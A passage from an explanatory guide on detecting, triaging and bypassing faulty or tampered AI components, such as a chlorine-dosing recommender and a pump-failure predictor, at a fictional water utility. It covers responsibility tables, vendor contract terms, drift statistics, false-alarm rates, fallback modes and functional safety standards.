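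Choosing the alarm threshold is part of detection, and to estimate false alarms the utility also needs to know how rare the real event is. CISA and its partners recommend comparing an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true ones, and some invented figures for the predictor show why. If each of the 60 pumps fails about once in five years, 12 fail in a year. With one verdict per pump per week, the predictor gives 3,120 verdicts a year, of which 12 come in the week before a failure. Suppose it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy weeks. It would raise about 11 correct alarms and 62 false ones, so about 98% of its verdicts would be right but six out of seven alarms would be false. If the maintenance manager doesn't know this in advance, an ordinary month could look like a malfunction, or technicians could learn to ignore the alarms.

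Most rows in the table describe incidents that can happen without an attacker, which fits the little evidence there is. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. All 169 came from public reports, which leave out attacks that nobody noticed and failures that companies kept quiet, and the period ends before language-model agents came into use. The share for a water utility in 2026 could be quite different. The 95% figure is still a good reason to involve process engineers in the analysis rather than leaving it to the security team.

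Brennen also recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The utility may therefore have to keep up the step in the "first action" column for that long. If it takes an extra hand sample every two hours while the recommender is out of use, it will take 252 samples in three weeks. One night operator could manage this for a shift or two but would then need help. The plan should state how long each fallback mode can last and who will provide the extra staff.

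### Who may bypass, and who must agree to a restart

Suppose the recommender proposes a much higher dose at 3 a.m., although the flow is steady and the last hand sample was normal. The plan has to specify whether the night operator should act or call someone.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes a sample responsibility matrix with a row for "Take Model Offline". The incident commander is accountable for the step, an AI or machine-learning engineer carries it out, legal and compliance staff are consulted, and the communications team is informed. The matrix has no column for plant operations or safety engineers. A second matrix, for a security operations centre, lists six roles, none of which is a control-room role.

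If the utility copied the first matrix, the operator would have to call the incident commander, probably an IT manager who is asleep. The commander would need an AI engineer, but the only one who knows the recommender works for the vendor, whose office opens at eight. Someone would also have to consult a lawyer. In practice, the operator could reject every proposal until morning, effectively bypassing the recommender without permission. That works because the recommender only advises. If it set the dose itself, a faulty model could stay in control for hours while the operator waited for permission.

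The Coalition for Secure AI offers the matrix as an example to adapt. It also recommends clarifying who has authority to disable a model or roll it back, and standardising fallback modes. The matrix is reasonable for a customer service chatbot, since taking the chatbot offline stops a service and the legal risk may be greater than the physical one. For a plant, though, "take offline" combines two steps that should be separate. The operator can bypass the model at once, which removes it from the decision path. An engineer should shut the model down later, because shutdown is less urgent and may destroy evidence. After a bypass, the recommender can keep running with nobody acting on its proposals. Brennen lists "surveillance vs. interdiction", meaning whether to watch a suspected attacker or cut them off, among nine topics for an AI incident policy. A bypass gives the utility time to make that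 choice, provided the attacker has no other way into the controls.

The utility could divide the work like this:

| Step | Who decides | Who does it | Who must agree first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a component for bypass without asking | Operations manager, in advance | Safety engineer tests the fallback mode | Shift operators |
| Bypass an approved component | Shift operator | Shift operator | Nobody |
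| Declare an AI incident | On-call operations manager | On-call operations manager | Nobody |
| Cut the vendor's remote access | On-call operations manager | IT security | Shift operator |
| Save logs and a copy of the model | IT security | Data scientist or vendor | Operations manager, if this could disturb the plant |
| Look for the cause | Operations manager | IT security and data scientist together | Nobody |
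| Shut the model down | Operations manager | Data scientist or vendor | IT security |
| Restart the component | Operations manager | Shift operator | Safety engineer, IT security, data scientist or vendor |

One person can bypass a component, but four must agree to restore it. A needless bypass of the recommender only wastes some chlorine and operator time, while a premature restart could put a faulty or tampered model back in control of the dose. All four must agree because each knows something the others don't: whether the plant is ready, whether the fallback limits still hold, whether an intruder remains, and whether the model performs as it did when the utility tested it.

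Giving a shift operator this much power carries two risks. Operators who distrust the AI might bypass it every night, and an attacker who knew the rule might fake a malfunction to push the plant into a fallback mode that is easier to attack. The utility can deal with the first risk by logging each bypass and reviewing it the next day without blaming anyone. The second is a reason to test the fallback mode as carefully as the AI. Neither is a good reason to make the operator wait. But the delegated authority should cover only components with a tested fallback, and some AI will not qualify. If a model balances a whole distribution network and manual operation needs three people, a lone operator who bypasses it could make matters worse. Such a network needs more staff on call, or the kind of automatic isolation that fast-acting agents require.

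A utility this size may have no data scientist and only one safety engineer. People can hold several roles, but whoever made the repair shouldn't be the only one to approve the restart. The plan should also name deputies and list their phone numbers, because a rule that four people must agree will fail if one of them is on holiday.

### Contract terms

The vendor has a role in three of the eight rows of the responsibility table, and it will do what its contract requires. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes that providers be responsible for the robustness of the model and the security of the servers it runs on, and that the organisations using the model be responsible for detecting incidents. Under this division, the utility has to notice a failure even when much of the evidence is on the provider's servers. Five contract terms would help, and if any of them is missing, the gap will become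 obvious during an incident.

The first is notice of unsafe behaviour. Suppose another customer tells the vendor on Tuesday that the recommender proposes too little chlorine when the water is cold and fast. This isn't a security vulnerability, so the vendor's disclosure policy doesn't apply, and the vendor starts work on a fix without telling its other customers. On Saturday, melted snow makes the water at the works cold and fast, and the night operator has to discover a fault the vendor has known about for four days. CISA and its partners want vendors to give this notice in addition to their usual vulnerability disclosures. A contract should add a deadline, such as 24 hours, and require the vendor to reach the control room as well as the purchasing department.

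Without access to logs, the utility may be unable to tell drift from tampering. Investigators would want the time, inputs, output and model version for each proposal, and the name of whoever approved it. If the vendor deletes these records after seven days, those from the start of a slow fault will be gone by the time anyone looks. *Secure by Demand* (2025), from CISA and its partners, advises buying OT products whose baseline version logs all actions in an open format, so that logging isn't a paid extra. In the joint principles, CISA and its partners also want logs to identify the AI separately from any ordinary user or machine. If the work-order agent uses the supervisor's account, nobody will be able to tell afterwards which of them created a dangerous order.

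The operator has to control the switch that disables AI features. Otherwise the operator may find during an incident that only the vendor can turn the recommender off, or that turning it off also closes the screen for setting the dose by hand. The joint principles recommend giving the operator this control and asking whether the product can work without constant access to the vendor's cloud. The utility should test the switch with the conventional controls running before it accepts the product, because a contract clause can't show that the rest of the system will keep working when the AI is off.

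The joint principles' list of vendor terms doesn't include notice of model updates, but it should. Suppose the predictor's vendor installs a new model on Thursday and half the pump rankings change on Friday. That matches the sign of hostile control in the failure table, so IT security could mistake the update for an attack and spend the weekend investigating it. *Secure by Demand* favours patching that the owner controls, but a vendor can change a model in its own cloud without anyone installing anything at the plant. The contract for such a model should require advance notice of updates, a version number with every output, and the option to stay on the old version while the utility tests the new one.

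Support hours are probably the first of the terms to cause trouble. A weekday help desk can't agree to a restart on Saturday, so the utility would stay in fallback mode until Monday. The contract should also set a time within which a qualified engineer responds, because a telephone number alone isn't enough if many utilities call at once. CISA and its partners warn that attackers target particular OT products rather than particular organisations, so one flaw could affect dozens of utilities on the same night. Buyers can also ask whether the manufacturer has a response plan for interruptions involving its products, one of the questions in *Secure by Demand*.

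It is doubtful that a utility serving 120,000 people can get these terms from a large manufacturer. CISA and its partners acknowledge that the cost of industrial cybersecurity falls disproportionately on operators, although manufacturers are better placed to improve the products. For buyers without a procurement team, CISA's *Priority Considerations for Operational Technology Owners and Operators When Purchasing Digital Products* (2025) condenses the security criteria into a table of questions for the vendor. Existing contracts are a bigger obstacle because OT equipment stays in service so long that the next chance to negotiate may be many years away.

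When a vendor refuses a term, the utility can decline the AI feature or record the gap in its inventory and plan around it. The inventory lists the predictor's version as "unknown" because its vendor gives no notice of updates. The maintenance manager can accept this because the fallback is a calendar of inspections. If the recommender's vendor also refused to give notice, that would be a reason not to connect the recommender at all.

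## Detecting a problem and telling a malfunction from an attack

The fictional utility needs signals that can reveal when an AI component's output is plausible but wrong. It also needs to know how much to trust an alarm, because most alarms will be false. And it has to act before anyone knows whether the cause is a broken instrument, a model that no longer matches the water conditions, or an intruder.

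### What to watch

| Signal | At the fictional utility | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model inputs | Flow, temperature, cloudiness and chlorine readings, compared with the training data | A poisoned model that fails on ordinary inputs |
| Model outputs | Proposed doses, and how often they sit at a limit | Wrong doses that look plausible |
| Version and hash | A daily comparison of the running model's hash with the one on file | Poisoned data in an approved retraining |
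| Actions of AI identities | Logins, file access and commands under each AI component's own account | An intruder who uses a staff account |
| Physical readings that bypass the model | Hand samples, and the level in the chlorine tank | Short faults between readings |

The Coalition for Secure AI lists 12 attributes to log for each AI interaction. About half suit a chlorine-dosing model, including the time, identity, model version, confidence score and drift measurements. The rest, such as prompt text, are for language models. None of the 12 is a physical reading, so the level in the chlorine tank is worth logging too. If the control screen shows a normal dose but the tank empties too slowly for that dose, the screen is wrong.

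The utility can't calculate a hash for the pump-failure predictor because the model runs in the vendor's cloud. With the vendor's agreement, the utility could instead send the same recorded readings every week for a fictitious 61st pump. If that pump's score changes, the model has probably changed.

### A control chart on the model's errors

A control chart plots a measurement over time against limits calculated from a period when everything worked. Suppose the recommender also forecasts how much chlorine will remain an hour after each dose. Its error is the forecast minus the analyser's reading an hour later. The utility could build the chart as follows:

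1. Collect the hourly errors from 30 days when staff know the model worked well.
2. Calculate their average and standard deviation, a measure of their usual spread. Suppose these are 0 and 0.05 milligrams per litre (mg/L).
3. Draw limits three standard deviations either side of the average, at −0.15 and +0.15 mg/L.
4. Plot each new error, and investigate any outside the limits.

If the errors follow a bell curve, 0.27% of normal ones, or about 24 a year, will fall outside the limits by chance. The chart detects sudden faults well but is slow to detect small ones. If the model became wrong by a steady 0.05 mg/L, only one error in 44 would cross a limit, so the alarm would take nearly two days on average. A running average would typically detect the same fault in about 11 hours. Each hour, the utility adds 20% of the newest error to 80% of the previous average. This smooths out the noise, so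 the limits can shrink to ±0.05 mg/L.

CISA applies this kind of chart to the model's outputs in its example of a predictive maintenance system. That makes sense for the pump predictor, because nobody can check its predictions until a pump fails. For the recommender, it is more useful to chart errors than outputs, since an unusually high dose may be correct for unusually dirty water.

The hourly chart can miss a faulty analyser because the same analyser supplies both an input to the forecast and the reading used to check it. The utility should keep a second chart that uses hand samples, even if operators take only three a day.

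### Measuring drift in the inputs

Control charts need a true answer to compare with the forecast. A drift statistic only needs the inputs, so it can give a warning before any errors appear. A common one is the population stability index (PSI), which compares how often readings fall into each of several ranges now and in the training data:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of training readings in range i, aᵢ is the share of recent readings in that range, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the results for all ranges. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical. The table shows an example calculation for cloudiness, using invented figures.

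| Cloudiness | Training data (e) | Last week (a) | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40% | 20% | 0.139 |
| Slightly cloudy | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| Cloudy | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Very cloudy | 10% | 25% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.326 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is a small change and one above 0.25 is a large one. These cut-offs come from credit scoring, so the utility should check them against its own past data. It should also compare new data with training data from similar conditions, because a week of snowmelt will always look unusual next to a whole year. Even a large PSI only means that the water has changed, and the model may still be handling it well.

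### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the utility checks the recommender every hour, or 8,760 times a year, and the recommender is wrong in 4 of those hours. The check catches 95% of the bad hours and raises a false alarm in 1% of the good ones. That false alarm rate is higher than the 0.27% on the ideal control chart because real errors rarely follow a bell curve exactly.

| | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
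|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly check alone | 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 | 8,756 × 0.01 = 87.6 | About 4% |
| Confirmed by a second check | 3.8 × 0.95 = 3.6 | 87.6 × 0.05 = 4.4 | About 45% |

The second check is a hand sample, which operators take only after an alarm. It also catches 95% of real faults, but its false-alarm rate is 5%, worse than the first check's. It still raises the share of alarms that are real more than tenfold, because it rules out 95% of the false ones. Operators have to take about 91 extra samples a year, fewer than two a week. Because the second check misses one real fault in 20, they shouldn't dismiss a recurring alarm on the basis of one reassuring sample.

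This calculation assumes the two checks go wrong independently. Suppose the second check also reads the chlorine analyser, and glitches in the analyser cause half of the first check's false alarms. The second check would confirm all 44 of those and about two others, so only about 7% of confirmed alarms would be real. Missed faults are a worse problem, because an analyser that reads too high would cause both checks to miss the fault. Two dashboards or two AI models that use the same sensor therefore count as one check.

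Published detection results can also mislead a buyer because test data contain far more attacks than occur at a real plant. *SRLR* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks on PLCs, describes a widely used dataset from a small-scale water treatment plant in which about 12% of the test data come from attacks. At that rate, 93% of the alarms from the hourly check above would be correct. At the utility, where 0.05% of hours are bad, only 4% are correct. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor how many false alarms to expect per month.

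### The triage order

The Coalition for Secure AI starts triage by confirming that a security incident has taken place, and assesses the impact afterwards. A plant should reverse this, because the process can become dangerous while people are still discussing the cause. Here is an order for the night operator who sees a strange proposal at 3 a.m.:

1. *Is the process safe now?* The operator keeps the last proven dose, bypasses the recommender, and takes a hand sample. If the sample is outside the safe range, correcting the water comes before every other question.
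2. *Do independent measurements agree?* The operator compares the hand sample with the analyser, and the reported dose with the fall in the chlorine tank. A mismatch suggests a faulty or falsified reading.
3. *Did the plant or the data pipeline change?* Examples are a different water source, a new batch of chlorine, a recalibrated instrument, or a historian that has started recording in different units.
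4. *Did the model or its settings change?* An engineer compares the version, hash and settings with the inventory and asks the vendor about updates.
5. *Are there signs of access or crafted input?* IT security looks for unexpected remote logins, edits to stored readings, actions by an AI identity outside its normal work, and inputs that are physically implausible.

The operator can do the first two steps in minutes without help. The third and fourth come before the fifth because they are quick and often explain the problem. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, lists data updates, retraining and the response to an earlier incident as points where AI systems can go wrong. Routine changes can also disrupt telecom services. Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins (2025), in *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, found that faulty software changes or updates were a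 cause in 14% of major European telecom incidents but led to 515 million lost user hours, compared with 331 million for cable cuts. If there are already signs of an intruder, such as a dose that changes without approval, IT security should start the fifth step at once, alongside the others.

The operator needs to stop using the recommender's proposals and measure the chlorine in the water before investigating the cause, because these steps are the same whether the recommender has drifted or an intruder has altered it. Bypassing the recommender is also a useful test. If the dose keeps changing afterwards, the problem lies elsewhere, perhaps in the PLC or the dosing pump.

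### Three causes that look alike

Suppose the recommender starts to propose slightly too little chlorine, and the amount left in the treated water falls by 0.02 mg/L a day. The average error, measured with hand samples, would take about a week to reach a control limit of 0.15 mg/L. The cause may be an analyser that reads too high, a model that has drifted, or an intruder who poisoned the data used in the last retraining. In all three cases, the operator would see ordinary proposals that are a little low for the first few days.

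| Cause | Analyser and hand sample | Flow, temperature and cloudiness | Model's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser fault | Disagree | Normal | Unchanged |
| Drift | Agree that chlorine is low | Often unlike the training data | Unchanged |
| Slow poisoning | Agree that chlorine is low | Normal | Changed, as after any retraining |

The analyser fault is the easiest to identify if somebody takes a hand sample. Drift and poisoning are harder to tell apart. A weaker batch of chlorine can make the model wrong while every input looks normal, and if the vendor retrained the model that week, nothing in the table distinguishes this from poisoning. An intruder could also time the tampering for the spring melt. To tell drift from poisoning, investigators have to examine the training data and earlier versions of the model, so staff should save both before anyone retrains it.

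### Experiments on telling the causes apart

Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HydroJEV*, tested several methods for this kind of diagnosis on a simulated water network with 388 junctions and 11 pumps. The task was to sort six-hour records into cyberattacks, physical faults, sensor faults, and normal but unusual operation. The attacks interfered with pumps and readings rather than with an AI model, but the operator's problem is similar.

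Jev, a fast AI model that needs no training examples, recognised only 34% of the attacks, compared with 60% to 71% of each other type of event. Hand-written rules recognised 32% of the attacks, and a conventional classifier trained on 200 labelled examples recognised 87%. When Mu and colleagues withheld examples of the kind of event they were testing, the classifier's overall score fell from about 0.91 to 0.24, roughly what guessing would achieve. Few utilities have labelled examples of attacks on their own plant, so 0.24 may be the more realistic figure for a new kind of attack.

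Mu and colleagues also tested accepting Jev's verdict that an event was harmless (normal operation or a sensor fault) only if the rules agreed. The share of accepted verdicts that were correct rose from 75% to 83%, and the number of physical faults wrongly dismissed fell from 8.4 to 1.9 per test set. This worked less well for unfamiliar events that imitated other causes, where 21 of the 76 records that both methods called harmless were attacks. Jev and the rules used the same evidence, so a falsified reading could mislead both.

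Mistaking a malfunction for an attack would waste investigators' time. The trained classifier mistook every case of pump wear, an unfamiliar fault, for an attack. Telling the two apart would probably be even harder in a real plant, because the same hydraulic model produced both the simulated events and the predictions used to judge them.

The experiment also shows how quickly false alarms add up across checks. Mu and colleagues set the threshold for each of ten checks so that about 2.5% of event-free results would exceed it. If a utility ran ten independent checks with such thresholds, at least one would trip in about 22% of ordinary periods. Setting thresholds from the plant's own quiet periods is still a good method, but the utility has to account for the combined false alarms from all its checks.

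A utility shouldn't treat a drift alarm as a sign of poisoning, or the lack of one as proof of clean data. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested whether a standard drift detector raised its alarms at poisoned samples in data for Internet of Things models. When the attack changed the data's labels, none of the alarms coincided with a poisoned sample. When it added noise, there was little overlap. In one test, one of the 24 alarms for the ordinary model coincided with a poisoned sample, as did one of the two alarms for a model trained to resist attacks. Requiring an exact match is strict, since a detector may react only after several errors.

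There is little research on poisoned industrial models. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have studied tampering with training data much less than adversarial inputs. The earlier industrial work it reviews mostly concerns detectors that keep learning while in use, whereas the recommender's vendor retrains it occasionally from stored data.

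### How often the cause is malicious

In the 2021 analysis that Brennen cites, only 5% of 169 AI incidents involved an attacker, but that figure is out of date. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which publishes a language model's classification of the whole AI Incident Database, reports that about half of the incidents were intentional. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026.

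The change mostly reflects new ways of using AI to harm people. Reports of malicious actors using AI rose eightfold from 2022, and deepfake videos are now a leading source of incidents, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up the vast majority of malicious incidents. In those cases somebody uses a working AI system to deceive a victim, so they provide little evidence of how often intruders tamper with a dosing model.

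The newer figure has the same reporting gaps as the older one because the database relies on news coverage and voluntary submissions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) adds that public databases can overcount some incidents, for example by splitting one incident into several entries, but probably still understate most kinds of harm.

Mandatory incident reports from infrastructure operators are a better guide to everyday failures, though they aren't specific to AI. Of the 188 major telecom incidents in Europe in 2024, Naydenov and colleagues attribute 60% to system failures, 19% to human error and 8% to malicious actions. Many of the malicious actions were cable cuts.

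Figures for all sectors look very different. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, recorded the causes in the table below. An incident can have more than one cause, and the table omits some categories.

| Year | All incidents | System failure or malfunction | Malicious actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,508 | 753 (50%) | 466 (31%) |
| 2025 | 1,954 | 447 (23%) | 941 (48%) |

CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team, argues in *Incident Reporting* (2026) that new EU reporting rules probably explain part of the apparent doubling of attacks in a year. In Austria's data, malicious incidents make up a much higher share of voluntary reports than of mandatory ones. CERT.at considers the EU figures unfit for decision-making. ENISA's 2025 total also includes 170 near misses and cyber threats, categories with no entries in earlier years.

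None of these sources gives a rate for AI components in infrastructure. An operator can reasonably expect most strange outputs to be malfunctions, since instruments fail and water quality changes far more often than intruders reach a treatment plant. That is a guess, but the same five triage questions would make sense in the same order even if half the incidents were attacks.

### Severity levels

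General scales for AI harm are too coarse for a plant. Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, presents one with five levels, designed for comparing worldwide risks. Its second level, "minor", includes severe injuries, and its top level starts at a million deaths. On this scale, a water utility would put nearly every incident in the bottom two levels. It could use these four instead:

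| Level | Physical consequence | Example | Internal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The operator rejects a strange proposal | Log it; the component's owner reviews it the next working day |
| 2 | The process changes but stays within limits, or the plant loses spare equipment | The dose is too high for three hours but still safe | Call the on-call operations manager |
| 3 | The process leaves its limits, but nobody is exposed | Under-chlorinated water is still in the works' storage tank | Stop the water leaving; call in the process and safety engineers |
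| 4 | People face a hazard or lose service | Under-chlorinated water reaches customers, or pressure fails in part of the town | Activate the full crisis team |

The level should reflect the worst that could plausibly happen before the next independent check, even if nothing has happened yet. If the night operator can't take a hand sample for two hours, and water from the works could reach customers within one hour, a suspected under-dose is level 4. The manager can lower the level as soon as a sample comes back normal.

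The operator can choose a severity level without knowing whether there was an attack, because the level doesn't depend on the cause. Signs of an intruder add a call to IT security at every level, and they can raise the level by making more serious harm plausible. For example, a single altered proposal that the operator rejected would normally be level 1, but it is level 4 if the intruder can also reach the PLC that runs the dosing pumps.

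## Bypassing an AI system and running the process without it

When the fictional utility can no longer trust its chlorine-dosing recommender, it can, from mildest to most drastic, require human approval, restrict the model's range, restore an earlier version, switch to conventional control, run the process manually, or shut the process down. Staff should start with the mildest option that would still be safe if the worst plausible explanation were true, rather than try each option in order while badly dosed water flows towards the town.

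### The six options

Requiring human approval suits AI that normally acts alone. Where AI rewrites control logic, CISA and its partners suggest using safety thresholds, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state to trigger human intervention. The plant keeps the AI's useful output, and staff can turn the requirement on quickly. Approval fails when people can't keep up or can't judge what they see. An operator can review one dose every 30 minutes, but a model that adjusts a valve every ten seconds would need 360 approvals an hour. The recommender already needs approval, so this option doesn't help if the operator approved the bad dose.

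The utility could instead narrow the range of doses that the PLC accepts. Suppose the PLC normally accepts 0.5 to 3 mg/L and the last proven dose is 1.2 mg/L. Limits of 1.0 and 1.4 mg/L would allow small corrections and rule out a dangerous jump, although a wrong dose within those limits would still get through. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes this design as a "safety cage". It also explains that if the limits are too simple, the AI ends up mimicking the limiter and adds nothing. Tight limits can also be dangerous, because they would block the right dose if a storm muddied the river and raised that dose to 1.8 mg/L.

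Restoring an earlier version is a reasonable option when the trouble started right after an update. It rarely helps with drift, because the older model was usually trained on data even less like the new conditions. After data poisoning, nobody may know which version was the last clean one. The old model may also need inputs in a form the plant no longer supplies, such as flow in different units, and installing it can overwrite evidence. Because the old model needs testing before anyone relies on it, restoring it is rarely the right first step during an overnight incident.

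For most failures of the recommender, conventional control is the best choice because engineers can predict what the PLC will do and one operator can supervise it. The PLC follows only the flow, so the operator has to change the setting when the water's cloudiness or temperature changes. At handover, control engineers usually want a "bumpless transfer", in which the controller taking over starts from the current output to avoid a jump. After an AI failure, the current output may be wrong, so the PLC should start from a stored dose that the utility has tested.

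If an intruder might control the programmable logic controller (PLC) as well as the AI system, manual operation may be the only way to keep supplying water. Staff set pumps and valves by hand, without the PLC. This is slow, tiring and easy to get wrong, and it needs far more people.

Shutdown is the safe state for many chemical processes, although stopping and restarting them also carries risks. But shutting down a water supply can lower the pressure in the pipes, which lets dirty groundwater in through leaks and leaves hospitals and fire crews without water. Staff can instead close the treatment works' outlet for a few hours while the town uses water stored in its reservoirs. A full shutdown makes sense only when staff have no other way to stop unsafe water from reaching people.

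### When removing the AI is itself a hazard

A plant changes after it adopts AI, and the old way of running it may no longer work. The change can happen so gradually that nobody records it.

Setpoints, for example, may need to change during a bypass. Because the recommender adjusts the chlorine dose every half hour, the utility can keep its safety margin small and dose at an average of, say, 1.2 mg/L. A fixed setting might need to be 1.6 mg/L to cope with dirtier water between adjustments. An operator who bypasses the recommender on a clear evening and leaves the dose at 1.2 mg/L may have under-chlorinated water by morning, because the last proven dose is safe only while the water quality stays the same. The higher dose uses a third more chlorine, so a tank that lasted 12 days now lasts nine. The recommender's forecasts also drive the chemical orders, so the bypass stops the ordering at the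 same time as it raises consumption.

Bypassing an AI system that schedules maintenance can leave a backlog of inspections that takes weeks to clear. Suppose a utility's pump-failure predictor has replaced fixed inspections for two years, and technicians have opened only the pumps it ranked highly. When the maintenance manager returns to fixed dates, most of the 60 pumps may be overdue at once. A crew that can inspect five a week would need up to 12 weeks to catch up, and should start with the pumps whose failure would do the most harm. The utility could avoid this backlog by continuing fixed inspections at a lower frequency, perhaps two-thirds of the old one, even while the predictor works well.

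Staffing changes are the hardest to reverse. If the utility went from two night operators to one because the recommender reduced the workload, one operator will have to do the work of two during a bypass.

In some plants, staff have to make the process easier to control before they can bypass the AI. For example, if a model lets an electricity company run a line close to its limit, the company should reduce the load on the line before removing the model. Staff should write this order into the playbook, because bypassing the AI first is sensible advice in other cases. To check whether a plant is ready for a bypass, staff can ask how it would run if it had never had the AI, and whether they could return it to that state at short notice.

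### A time budget for the night shift

An operator can reject a strange proposal in seconds. The more dangerous case is a sudden fault in which the operator has already approved a dose that is far too low. At the fictional utility, badly dosed water reaches the first customer in 90 minutes.

| Step | Duration | Elapsed if the operator decides | Elapsed if a manager must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
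| Detection | 20 minutes | 20 | 20 |
| Confirmation | 15 minutes | 35 | 35 |
| Wait for night-time approval | 45 minutes | No wait | 80 |
| Decision | 10 minutes | 45 | 90 |
| Switchover | 15 minutes | 60 | 105 |
| Result | | 30 minutes left | 15 minutes too late |

Waiting for approval takes longer than confirmation, decision and switchover combined, and it delays the start of the switchover until the water reaches the first customer. This delay is the practical reason to let the shift operator bypass the recommender without asking.

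The switchover corrects the dose only for new water. An hour's worth of badly dosed water is already on its way and will reach the first customer in 30 minutes, so someone has to close a valve ahead of it. If the last suitable valve is ten minutes upstream of that customer, the operator has 20 minutes to close it.

If operators switch over straight after detection and confirm the fault afterwards, the dose is right from minute 35 instead of minute 60, which leaves 25 fewer minutes of bad water to hold back. The drawback is that each false alarm causes a needless bypass. With the 91 alarms a year from the hourly check described earlier, the operators would bypass the recommender nearly twice a week, which is a nuisance but also gives them good practice at running without it.

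The time budget depends on how fast the water moves. If the flow is 50% higher, the water arrives in 60 minutes and the margin disappears, so the utility should calculate the budget at its highest normal flow. The budget does not cover slow faults, which the utility depends on regular hand samples to detect. TR 5469 makes the related point that when a process responds slowly, the monitor has to trigger the switch while the backup controller can still reach a safe state.

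### Changes to functional safety procedures

The usual approach to functional safety is set out in IEC 61508, a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and IEC 61511, which applies it to safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Under both, engineers identify hazardous events, estimate the risk of each, and specify protective functions reliable enough to reduce that risk to a tolerable level. They test these functions and control any changes for as long as the plant runs. A water utility may not have to follow either standard, but the method works for its dosing system.

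#### New failure states

The failure analysis done during preparation covers the AI component. The hazard analysis should also cover the bypass, because people can make mistakes during the handover and the fallback can fail.

| Failure state | What could happen | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Dose stays at the AI's last value after a bypass | The wrong dose continues while the screen says "bypassed" | PLC loads a stored, tested dose |
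| Operator and PLC are in different modes | The operator enters a dose that has no effect | Screen shows the PLC's actual mode; operator checks the pump speed |
| AI reconnects after a server restart | Faulty proposals return unnoticed | Only a person at the PLC can end the bypass |
| AI and fallback share a faulty flow meter | The bypass changes nothing | Hand sample after every switchover |
| Fallback outlasts staff or supplies | Operators miss samples, or chlorine runs out | Time limit for each fallback mode, with a named relief team |

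#### Keeping protection independent

Suppose the utility has a separate protective device that closes the works' outlet when a second analyser measures too little chlorine. The recommender isn't part of this device, but it can affect how often the device has to act, which is called the "demand rate". This puts the recommender at level C in TR 5469, which sorts uses of AI by their influence on safety. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety system but has an indirect effect, for example by changing the demand rate. Level A covers AI inside the safety system, level B covers AI that engineers use only to develop that system, and level D covers AI that cannot affect the safety function because engineers have separated the two well enough.

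The demand rate matters because no protective device works every time. Suppose this one fails on one demand in 100. If chlorine falls to the limit once in 20 years, unsafe water gets past the device once in 2,000 years on average. If a poor model causes such a fall every two years, unsafe water gets past the same device once in 200 years. A good model might make demands rarer, but the safety engineer shouldn't count on this when choosing the device, because the benefit disappears whenever operators bypass the model.

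The protective device also needs instruments separate from the recommender's. If both read the same chlorine analyser, one fault can cause the under-dose and stop the device from acting. An intruder could do the same through a remote connection that reaches both. According to IEC's description of the third edition of IEC 61508, the series sets no requirements of its own for malicious action beyond the hazard and risk analysis, and refers readers to separate security standards. A protective device can therefore comply with the safety standard and still be open to attack.

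#### Changes made under pressure

Under IEC 61511, engineers should analyse how a change to a safety system could affect safety before they make it, and get the change authorised. During an incident, tired staff may skip these steps. Suppose the low-chlorine alarm keeps sounding after a bypass, and somebody lowers its threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 mg/L to stop it. The incident ends, nobody restores the threshold, and three weeks later the alarm does not sound during a real under-dose.

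The utility can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which changes the operator may make alone. These are prepared changes, such as bypassing the recommender or loading the stored dose, and the operator only has to log them. Improvised changes, such as a new alarm threshold or an edit to the PLC's program, need the safety engineer's agreement by telephone, even at night. The log should record the old value, the new value and an expiry time, and the day shift should reverse the change unless the engineer renews it.

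The word "bypass" can also confuse operators. In functional safety documents it usually means disabling a protective function, for instance so a technician can test a sensor. A hurried operator who reads "apply bypass" might switch off the protection instead of the AI. The procedure should name the component and the exact switch.

#### The state of the standards

Standards for AI in functional safety are still incomplete. TR 5469 explains concepts and possible methods, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. It notes that mature safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it. It divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I with existing safety standards, and Class II with additional methods. When the report came out in 2024, there was no known way to show sufficient risk reduction for Class III.

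A successor that will set requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the first part will include non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI, which is what most operators need. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when the ISO/IEC comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

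Draft text for the third edition of IEC 61508, published by BSI, the British standards body, applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II in combination with TS 22440. Part 2 of the new edition reached the final-draft stage on 29 May 2026, according to the IEC project record. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, so the 2010 edition remains the one to use for now. For the process industries, IEC (2026) issued a new complete set of IEC 61511 in June.

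An operator needn't wait for these, because the usage levels in TR 5469 already give a safety engineer and a vendor a common way to discuss where an AI component sits. It is worth checking immediately whether a model keeps learning during operation, since the report's example scheme allows this only at level D. If the recommender's vendor wanted to switch on continuous learning, the utility would first have to separate the recommender much more thoroughly from the protection.

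### How long can people run the plant?

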